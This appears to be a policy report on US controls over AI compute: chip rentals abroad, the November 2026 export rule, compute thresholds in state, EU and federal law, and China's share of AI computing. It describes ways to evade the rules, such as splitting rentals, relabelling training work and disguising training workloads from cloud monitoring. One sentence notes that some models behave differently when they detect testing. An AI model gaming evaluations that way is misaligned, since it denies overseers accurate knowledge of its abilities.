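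Export law covers exports and reexports of goods, and their transfer to a new user or use within a foreign country. In January 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software, allowing a foreign customer to use a program on an American server without a licence if the customer could not download it or obtain controlled technology.

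In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a cloud provider if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warned Americans not to support such training. The guidance did not cover ordinary commercial models, and suppliers seldom know how a cloud provider's customers will use their models. In January 2026 BIS required screening of remote users, but only for chips sold to China itself.

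### A rental in Malaysia

Suppose a Shanghai company wants 2,000 Nvidia H200s for 60 days to train a language model. Buying them would cost $60 million at $30,000 a chip, and BIS would normally refuse a sale to the company's own data centre in Malaysia. Renting them from a Malaysian-owned operator would cost about $8.6 million, for 2.88 million chip-hours at $3 per chip-hour. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on Nvidia chips of about the same speed.

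| Step | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The operator buys the chips | No licence in practice | Licence needed for Malaysia |
| The Shanghai company rents them | Not an export | Licence needed above a set amount of computing |
| It trains a commercial model | No further licence | No further licence |
| It downloads the weights to China | Control on weights existed but BIS did not enforce it | BIS has removed that control |

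The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer chips if the parties know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule still regulates the chips rather than remote access itself. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who owns its customer.

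Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. It takes 758 H200s or 334 of the newer B200s to exceed that threshold. The Shanghai company's 2,000 H200s total 31.7 million. Data centres count together if they are networked to share work as one system.

If the operator bought its chips for Malaysian customers and found the Shanghai company later, it would need a licence for the change of use. An operator that was already providing this much computing to Chinese companies has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators who relied on the 2009 advice may dispute any penalty for those rentals.

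The new rule still treats renting chips more leniently than owning them. BIS will review rental applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad.

### What the November rule leaves open

The threshold permits a fairly large project. With 757 H200s, just under the limit, the Shanghai company could match DeepSeek's chip-hours in about five months. It might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training one model across separate sites is slow and difficult, but inference is easy to divide because each site can run its own copy of the finished model. The rule therefore restricts large training runs more than it restricts widespread use of a model.

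The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a customer. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. But a company could also use the same chips to train a language model, and the exemption gives it a reason to describe its rental as recommendation work. An operator would need to know what the chips are computing to check that description.

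Chips in the United States appear to fall outside the new control, because nobody exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia would still have to comply with sanctions and the restrictions on military uses. But the 2009 position still seems to apply to ordinary commercial work.

### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

No reliable total exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no estimate when it announced the rule, and cloud contracts do not appear in customs records. The public evidence consists mainly of individual deals that journalists have uncovered:

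- In March 2025 engineers from a Chinese company reportedly flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.
- An Indonesian telecoms company reportedly bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for some $100 million in 2025, with the Shanghai company INF Tech as the intended user.
- In March 2026 ByteDance, which developed TikTok, was reportedly planning to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

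If the Malaysian servers held eight H100-class chips each, they had about three times the computing power that now requires a licence. The Indonesian cluster had roughly seven times that threshold, and the ByteDance project would have more than a hundred times. The threshold is low enough to cover the rentals that have attracted attention. These cases are a poor basis for estimating the whole market, though, because reporters look for large and controversial deals, and planned deals may not go ahead. Researchers counting Chinese computing power also need to separate rented chips from smuggled ones, which are in China and which no foreign operator can disconnect.

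### Customer checks and the bills in Congress

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which Trump signed in January 2021, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

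The November 2026 rule brings back part of the idea by requiring data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by Chinese companies, to find out whether a licence is needed. These checks are for complying with an export control, and the rule does not create a general duty to identify every foreign customer or to send the government regular reports.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would let the Commerce Department require a licence to use a controlled chip over a network, as it does to ship one. The requirement could therefore cover chips in Virginia as well as Malaysia. The House passed the Act 369–22 in January 2026, and a companion bill, S. 3519, is in the Senate. In June, more than 20 security experts and advocates asked congressional leaders to include the Act and four other measures in the annual defence bill, according to FDD Action's *National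 Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026).

The Remote Access Security Act seems to have been left out of the House defense bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report of 8 December, names only those three acts. The November rule is unlikely to be the reason, because Chow had already reported in July that lawmakers were adding three measures. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it or Congress adds it to another bill.

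The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, is much milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give them legal clarity. That could help a company that suspects a customer but fears breaking privacy law, though it would do nothing about companies that prefer not to look for misuse. The bill would also lapse in January.

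### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who holds the account, how the customer pays, and how many chips the customer uses for how long. It can usually measure electricity use and network traffic too. It can use these records to calculate an upper limit on how much computing the customer did. For example, 2,000 H200 chips can perform at most 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, or about 4.1 × 10^24 at 40% of full speed. But the provider cannot tell from these records whether the customer trained a chatbot or a weather model.

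The customer's name doesn't always show who is using the chips, because the account may belong to a Singapore reseller that rents the chips to others, or to a new company whose real owner is hard to trace. Large customers often rent whole machines and install their own software, so the provider sees less of what they run. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep data encrypted while they process it, which protects a hospital's records from the cloud company's staff but also hides a prohibited training run from them.

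Patterns of use may help distinguish training from inference without exposing the data. In training, thousands of chips typically calculate in step, exchange updates to the weights, and repeat, which produces a regular rhythm in power use and internal traffic for weeks. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load rises and falls with demand.

Related experiments suggest that such signals carry a lot of information. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded the electricity use of a rack of computers while it ran various scientific programs. They could recognise particular programs with precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of a program's actual runs that are detected) of up to about 95%. However, the programs were standard benchmarks, and nobody was trying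 to disguise them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both classifying and verifying AI workloads as unsolved problems.

A method for detecting prohibited training runs with a 5% error rate would raise many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs in a year and 100 of them are prohibited training runs. If the method catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An alarm would justify asking the customer questions, but not cutting off the customer's access.

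Training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from those that score well. Generating the answers is inference, and much of the run therefore resembles the workload of a busy chatbot. A customer could also disguise the rhythm of training by adding pauses or useless calculations, though this would make the run longer and more expensive.

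### Cutting off a renter

Supporters of allowing rental argue that it keeps the chips outside China, where the Chinese government cannot seize them and the provider can disconnect a customer at any time. They also argue that Chinese developers would remain dependent on American technology and that the United States could learn something about their work. Selling the chips gives up most of that control as soon as they arrive.

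Gottheimer objects that China can dodge export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule for the same reason in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A rented chip does the same work as an owned one, so if an export ban doesn't cover rental, Chinese companies can still build models with chips they can't buy.

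Disconnection is a stronger threat to a customer running a model than to one training a model. A company that runs a chatbot on rented chips needs them every day, and losing them would stop the service, while a company training a model needs them only until the model is finished. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry it to China in about nine minutes. After that, disconnecting the customer prevents only the next training run. This is a good reason to be stricter about large training runs than about inference, which the threshold does only indirectly.

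The argument for rental also assumes that the provider will cooperate with the United States. Microsoft has to obey an American order about its data centre in Malaysia, but a local operator might refuse, and Washington could pressure it mainly by withholding new chips. In the November rule, BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Such threats may persuade governments to police their data centres, but they also make it riskier for a country to build an industry on American chips.

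Licensed rental from American providers, with identity checks and a firm limit on training, seems a better compromise than a ban or the old exemption. Honest customers would still lose some privacy. Passport details and ownership records attract thieves, and detailed monitoring of workloads could expose trade secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns that governments or companies could also use hardware monitoring to watch legitimate users. Checking identities only above a high level of use would exempt most customers, and providers could keep usage records to themselves unless officials had grounds to request them.

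The effect on American companies' foreign sales depends on who has to follow the rule. The January 2024 proposal covered American cloud companies and their resellers, so a foreign customer who disliked the checks could have gone to a foreign competitor. The November rule applies to the chips, so a Malaysian operator with Nvidia hardware faces the same limit as Amazon, while a Chinese cloud company that uses only Chinese chips is not covered. The chipmakers may lose more than the cloud companies, because some operators in Southeast Asia buy chips specifically for Chinese customers. ByteDance's project in Malaysia reportedly involved more than $2.5 billion of hardware.

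## Compute thresholds as triggers for legal duties

The November 2026 cloud rule depends on how much computing power a customer rents at one time, but most AI laws that mention compute depend on the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds a law's threshold takes on legal duties, such as reporting to a government or publishing safety plans. The European Union and California already have such laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had a reporting threshold from October 2023 to January 2025. It now has no mandatory threshold, although several bills in Congress would create one.

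### A filter that works before training ends

Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes experts weeks, and developers release far too many models for regulators to test them all. A compute threshold is a simple way to decide which ones to examine. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the first full case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute roughly tracks a model's capabilities, is easy to measure, and can be checked by outsiders. They recommend using thresholds only to select models for closer scrutiny, and basing any required safeguards on tests of the model itself.

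Sara Hooker made the first full case against relying on compute thresholds, also in 2024, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to be reliable.

A compute threshold can apply before training starts because a developer has to reserve chips and plan the run in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that crossing a threshold could prompt an audit at that stage. The burden on industry would be small, since only a few companies can train models at this scale, and each does so once or twice a year.

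For language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those. For each token, each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the training program calculates how to adjust it.

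Suppose a developer plans a model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data. The run would take

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just above the threshold in most American laws and bills. An H200 running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Reaching 10^26 in that time therefore takes about 29,000 H200s, and renting them at $3 an hour would cost about $210 million. xAI's Colossus, as it was in March 2025, could have done the same work in about two weeks.

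The choice of threshold depends on how cautious a government wants to be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the options that Heim and Koessler described. A threshold of 10^26, above the frontier at the time, would cover only future models, whose abilities are hard to predict. One of 10^25, at the frontier, would cover models that may already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious, but it could burden many developers unnecessarily.

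### What the laws require

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results; report large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | 10^26 operations, closed models only | Get a licence to export the weights, with exemptions for allies | Never enforced; removed November 2026 |
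| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information; report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with a revenue test | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

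President Biden's 2023 order relied on the government's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected model weights from theft, and how their models performed when testers tried to make them cause harm. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

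The order's biological threshold was a thousand times lower than its general one, because a model that designs proteins or genomes may be dangerous at a much smaller scale. About 29 H200 chips could reach the biological threshold in 100 days. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in 2024, used roughly ten times the threshold amount of compute.

The US Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) used a compute threshold to control exports of trained models. It extended US jurisdiction to weights produced abroad in data centres containing controlled American chips, and to modified versions of those weights. It also warned American cloud companies that a foreign customer training a model above the threshold might export the weights illegally.

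Under California's law, every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must, among other duties, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's code of practice also sets reporting deadlines by severity.

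These laws apply to developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have imposed duties on companies that provide computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. An Illinois bill similar to the California and New York laws was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

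The EU threshold is one-tenth of the American ones, and about 2,900 H200s could reach it in 100 days. It is also more flexible. A model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it has comparable capabilities.

### The National Security Agency's classified test

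The Trump administration's replacement for the 2023 reporting duties has no published compute threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told officials to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

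Cyber capability is the only criterion in the order. A model that was excellent at finding software vulnerabilities could qualify however little compute its developer used. The definition would exclude a much larger model that was poor at hacking, as well as a model that could help design a pathogen but had weak cyber skills. The 2023 order would probably have covered the model that could help design a pathogen if its developer had trained it mainly on biological data.

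Participation is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The NSA must run its benchmarking process whether or not companies take part (Breaking Defense, 2026).

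A secret test makes it harder for developers to prepare for the results and for others to check them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would qualify, and that foreign developers might hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency. Publishing the hacking tasks would show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous and let developers train models to do well or badly on them. That is a reason to keep the tasks secret, but it does not explain why the rules of the voluntary framework are secret too.

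Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the framework, but that the administration did not plan to publish the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and said it was unclear which models it covered. By contrast, a developer can calculate whether a model will cross a threshold of 10^26 operations without asking an intelligence agency.

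### Better algorithms and a growing number of models

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. If that pace has continued, abilities that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would now take about 4 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold.

Hooker illustrates the problem with Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023 that performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, released the following year. By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 7 × 10^23, so the better model used less than a fifth as much compute.

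Regulators could instead count "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. If a new method halved the compute needed for the same result, each operation using it would count twice. This would track capabilities more closely than the raw total, but it would be much harder to calculate because regulators would have to estimate the gain from methods that companies keep secret.

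The companies with the most compute can also use better algorithms in their larger training runs, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. A threshold would therefore give a government some warning of dangerous new abilities, but it would not stop smaller developers from reproducing those abilities a year or two later, once they have become cheap.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, found no known model above 10^26 operations early in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

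*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast of models above it | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast assumes that past trends in spending and chip supply broadly continue. If the forecast is right, an office designed to review a handful of models would have to review dozens, many of them ordinary products by then. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California that a threshold could cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

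### Computing after training and learning from other models

A developer can also improve a model after the main training run, for example by reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. The California law and the main federal bill count the compute used for this toward the model's total. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A harmful modification could use far less than that.

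Inference is harder to cover. A finished model often does better on a difficult problem if it can write out a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters that makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would therefore use

2 × 10^11 × 10^4 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^18 operations.

That is one fifty-millionth of 10^26, so adding it to the training total would make no difference, even if the extra attempts let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing compute thresholds do not address inference. It still recommends the thresholds as a first check on models during training, with other rules for what happens afterwards.

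Cost limits how widely people can use this method. A user who needs 1,000 attempts pays about 1,000 times as much, which is affordable for one important cyberattack but not for millions of everyday questions. Regulators could also require developers to test models with large amounts of inference compute, so that the results show what a determined user could achieve. But the developer of a model below the threshold might never have to run those tests.

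Distillation is a bigger problem for thresholds because it can reduce the compute needed to run a model with strong abilities, as well as to train it. Training a small model with 70 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, many written by a stronger model, takes about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, which is a fifth of the EU threshold and about 2% of the American one. The small model is usually weaker than the stronger model, but it may keep much of the ability that concerns a regulator. American officials accuse Chinese companies of using distillation on a large scale.

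The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 tried to deal with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total is another option, but it would cover thousands of small models whose developers had merely used a chatbot's answers as training data. The EU's guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

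A rule against the unauthorised copying of a model's outputs would probably deal with distillation better than a lower threshold. It would put the burden on the company with the stronger model, which can see who is sending it millions of questions. The rule would not work for open-weight models, because anyone can run them privately.

### Split runs and counting errors

Splitting a training run among several data centres does not change the total number of operations, so the developer still has the same duties under every law in the table. But if five cloud companies each supplied a fifth of the chips for a run of 10^26 operations, each would see only 2 × 10^25.

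The 2023 order's cluster threshold covered only machines in a single data centre, which made it easier to avoid by splitting a cluster across sites. A company with two data centres, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would not have had to report either, though the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still have had to report it. Regulators could combine cloud companies' records if they knew which accounts belonged to the same developer, but knowing that depends on customer checks that Commerce never made mandatory.

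The laws depend heavily on developers' honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify reported compute totals or discover undisclosed training runs. California's law protects employees who report certain safety risks and violations, and a large company would find it hard to hide a false total from everyone who worked on a run. Whistleblowers offer much less protection against a developer that is small and secretive or based abroad.

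Even an honest developer can get the total wrong. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Three ways of estimating its training compute give different results:

| Method | Estimate | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 2.79 million chip-hours at 40% of top speed | 4.0 × 10^24 | No |
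| 6ND with all parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The third method is wrong for this kind of model. The first two differ by about a fifth, mainly because the chips may not have run at exactly 40% of their top speed. An error of this size matters only near the threshold, and large training runs often differ several-fold in compute. EU guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true total.

The choice of what to count can affect a compute total more than how it is measured. A law might include or exclude failed runs, experiments, and the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. The 2023 order's cluster threshold also left the numerical precision of the operations unclear. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 101,000 H200s with 16-bit numbers, but half as many with 8-bit numbers. A threshold could adjust for bit length, as total processing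 performance does in export law, or specify how to count each type of operation.

### Capability tests and company-level triggers

Capability tests measure what a regulator cares about. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. These evaluations show that testing before release is practical when companies cooperate.

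But testing every model would be expensive, and a full test isn't possible until the model exists. By then someone might have stolen the weights, or the developer might already be using the model internally. A test can also miss abilities that a skilled user would find later, and some models behave differently when they detect they are being tested. Regulators still need a cheap way to decide which models to test and when to start.

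*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish, within six months, a hazard scale for AI modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. More dangerous models would need stronger protections. The scale would be a good basis for deciding what a developer must do, but someone would still have to determine each model's hazard level.

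Other proposals regulate the company instead of the model. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), training compute is a poor trigger because powerful AI systems combine several models with other software and use a lot of compute while running. A trigger based on a company's research spending would cover all its work, including internal experiments and models that are never released to the public. Spending is also easier to audit than operations, and a developer cannot avoid the trigger by splitting its compute among several small models.

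*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts for Governor Newsom, considered company-level triggers generally undesirable at the time. It also advised against using training compute alone, because compute does not show how many people use a model or for what purpose. If a law used compute at all, the report recommended treating it as a first filter.

Revenue is the weakest of these measures for national security. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it can miss a laboratory that spends billions on a dangerous model before selling anything. A threshold based on research spending would catch that laboratory, but it could also catch a large company that spends just as much on harmless systems. It seems best to use compute or research spending to find the developers, and tests to determine their duties. This would not cover narrow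 biological models, which need a separate, much lower threshold.

Updating a threshold would address some objections to a fixed number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that every threshold come with a way to change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, while California's technology department can only make annual recommendations to the legislature.

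A law could also define the threshold relative to the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a model could stop being covered merely because a competitor had trained a larger one. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' runs, which companies often keep secret.

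### Triggers in the federal bills

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July 2026. They took its main provisions from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Like other bills of this Congress, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law.

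The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines training compute with revenue and spending on AI development. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts training, a model above 10^26 operations. Its duties then depend on its finances over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
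| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed outside organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Because a company must meet both financial tests, a laboratory that spent $5 billion but had no revenue would not even count as a large developer. A company that sold many AI products but never trained a model above 10^26 operations would also avoid these duties. The bill would let the Commerce Department temporarily suspend a frontier model's training, use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would apply to all frontier developers, including the laboratory with no revenue.

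The bill would also bar Commerce from ever lowering the thresholds. The department would review them at least every two years, taking into account better algorithms and hardware, and could raise them. But better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, it would fall to an eighth in two years, so a model with the abilities of a 10^26 run would need only about 1.3 × 10^25. Commerce could recognise the problem but would need Congress to fix it. The rule protects companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but allowing changes in both directions, with a public explanation, would be more sensible.

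The July text also misprints the threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, or 260 operations, instead of 10 to the power of 26. Read literally, the text would cover almost every general-purpose model ever trained. Congress would presumably correct this before passing the bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, sets its compute threshold in dollars instead. It would cover AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of compute at current market prices, if the company also earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. At $3 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, $100 million buys about 4.7 × 10^25 operations on H200s. If rental prices halved, it would buy twice as many, so the threshold in operations would rise automatically as computing became cheaper. But it would also move with chip shortages and depend on which provider's prices the government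 used. Covered companies would have to be able to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain serious incidents.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is stricter about testing. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department has classified facilities and weapons experts, but it would also need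 staff who could test AI systems as fast as companies release them.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing of models above 10^25 operations and for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, Quartz (2026) reported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. OpenAI had published a federal plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had given much more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to define the thresholds. A company can benefit from these priorities because states would lose their powers before anyone knew which models the federal rules covered.

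### Waiting periods and limits on AI research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This duty would depend less on the model's size than on its jump in capability and the company's use of it to develop AI. A law would have to define how large a jump counts as "much stronger".

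A compute threshold alone would not work well for this purpose. Two models might both exceed 10^26 operations and have similar capabilities, and a better training method could make a model much more capable without using more compute. Regulators would need capability tests, and probably access to the company's internal records to see what its models were doing. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This is a useful trial of the procedure, but the wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, and Anthropic can abandon it because it is voluntary.

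A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026 shows how a legislature might write such a limit. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from April 2027 these developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier AI research, including training and experiments. They would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they want to slow AI development, and they have advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

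To enforce the research cap, a regulator would have to classify how a company uses its chips throughout the year, whereas an ordinary threshold requires one compute total for each model. A company could use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and generate training data in the afternoon, and some customer conversations might later become training data too. Because the cap would be a percentage, a company that doubled its total compute could also double its research compute without breaking the rule.

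## What restricting China's chips has achieved

US export controls have probably left China with far less AI computing power than its companies would have bought in an open market. The effect on Chinese models looks smaller, since the best of them trail the best American models by months. Officials first justified the controls as a way to slow China's armed forces, but there is almost no public evidence on whether the controls have done so.

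### Three aims and how to judge them

When BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, it said China was using them to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Limiting China's total computing power has since become an aim in its own right, reflected in both the 50% cap on H200 exports and the April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

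The restrictions have achieved their military aim if China's forces have fewer or worse AI systems than they would have had with free access to chips. Outsiders cannot see which systems those forces have or which they would have had.

Chip controls would succeed in protecting the American lead in AI if Chinese models trailed American ones by longer than they would have without the controls. But a seven-month lead is of little use to the Pentagon if it takes a year to clear a new model for classified networks.

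Limiting China's total computing power is the easiest aim to check, because researchers can estimate China's share of the world's computing power and see whether it is rising. To measure the restrictions' effect, they still have to guess how much China would have bought without them.

### China's share of the world's AI computing

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and their share had fallen over time. The estimate adds up sales of leading chips, including Huawei's, and leaves out smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and cloud computing, and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world total. Epoch AI's October figure of about 10% of the compute added since 2022 lies between the two.

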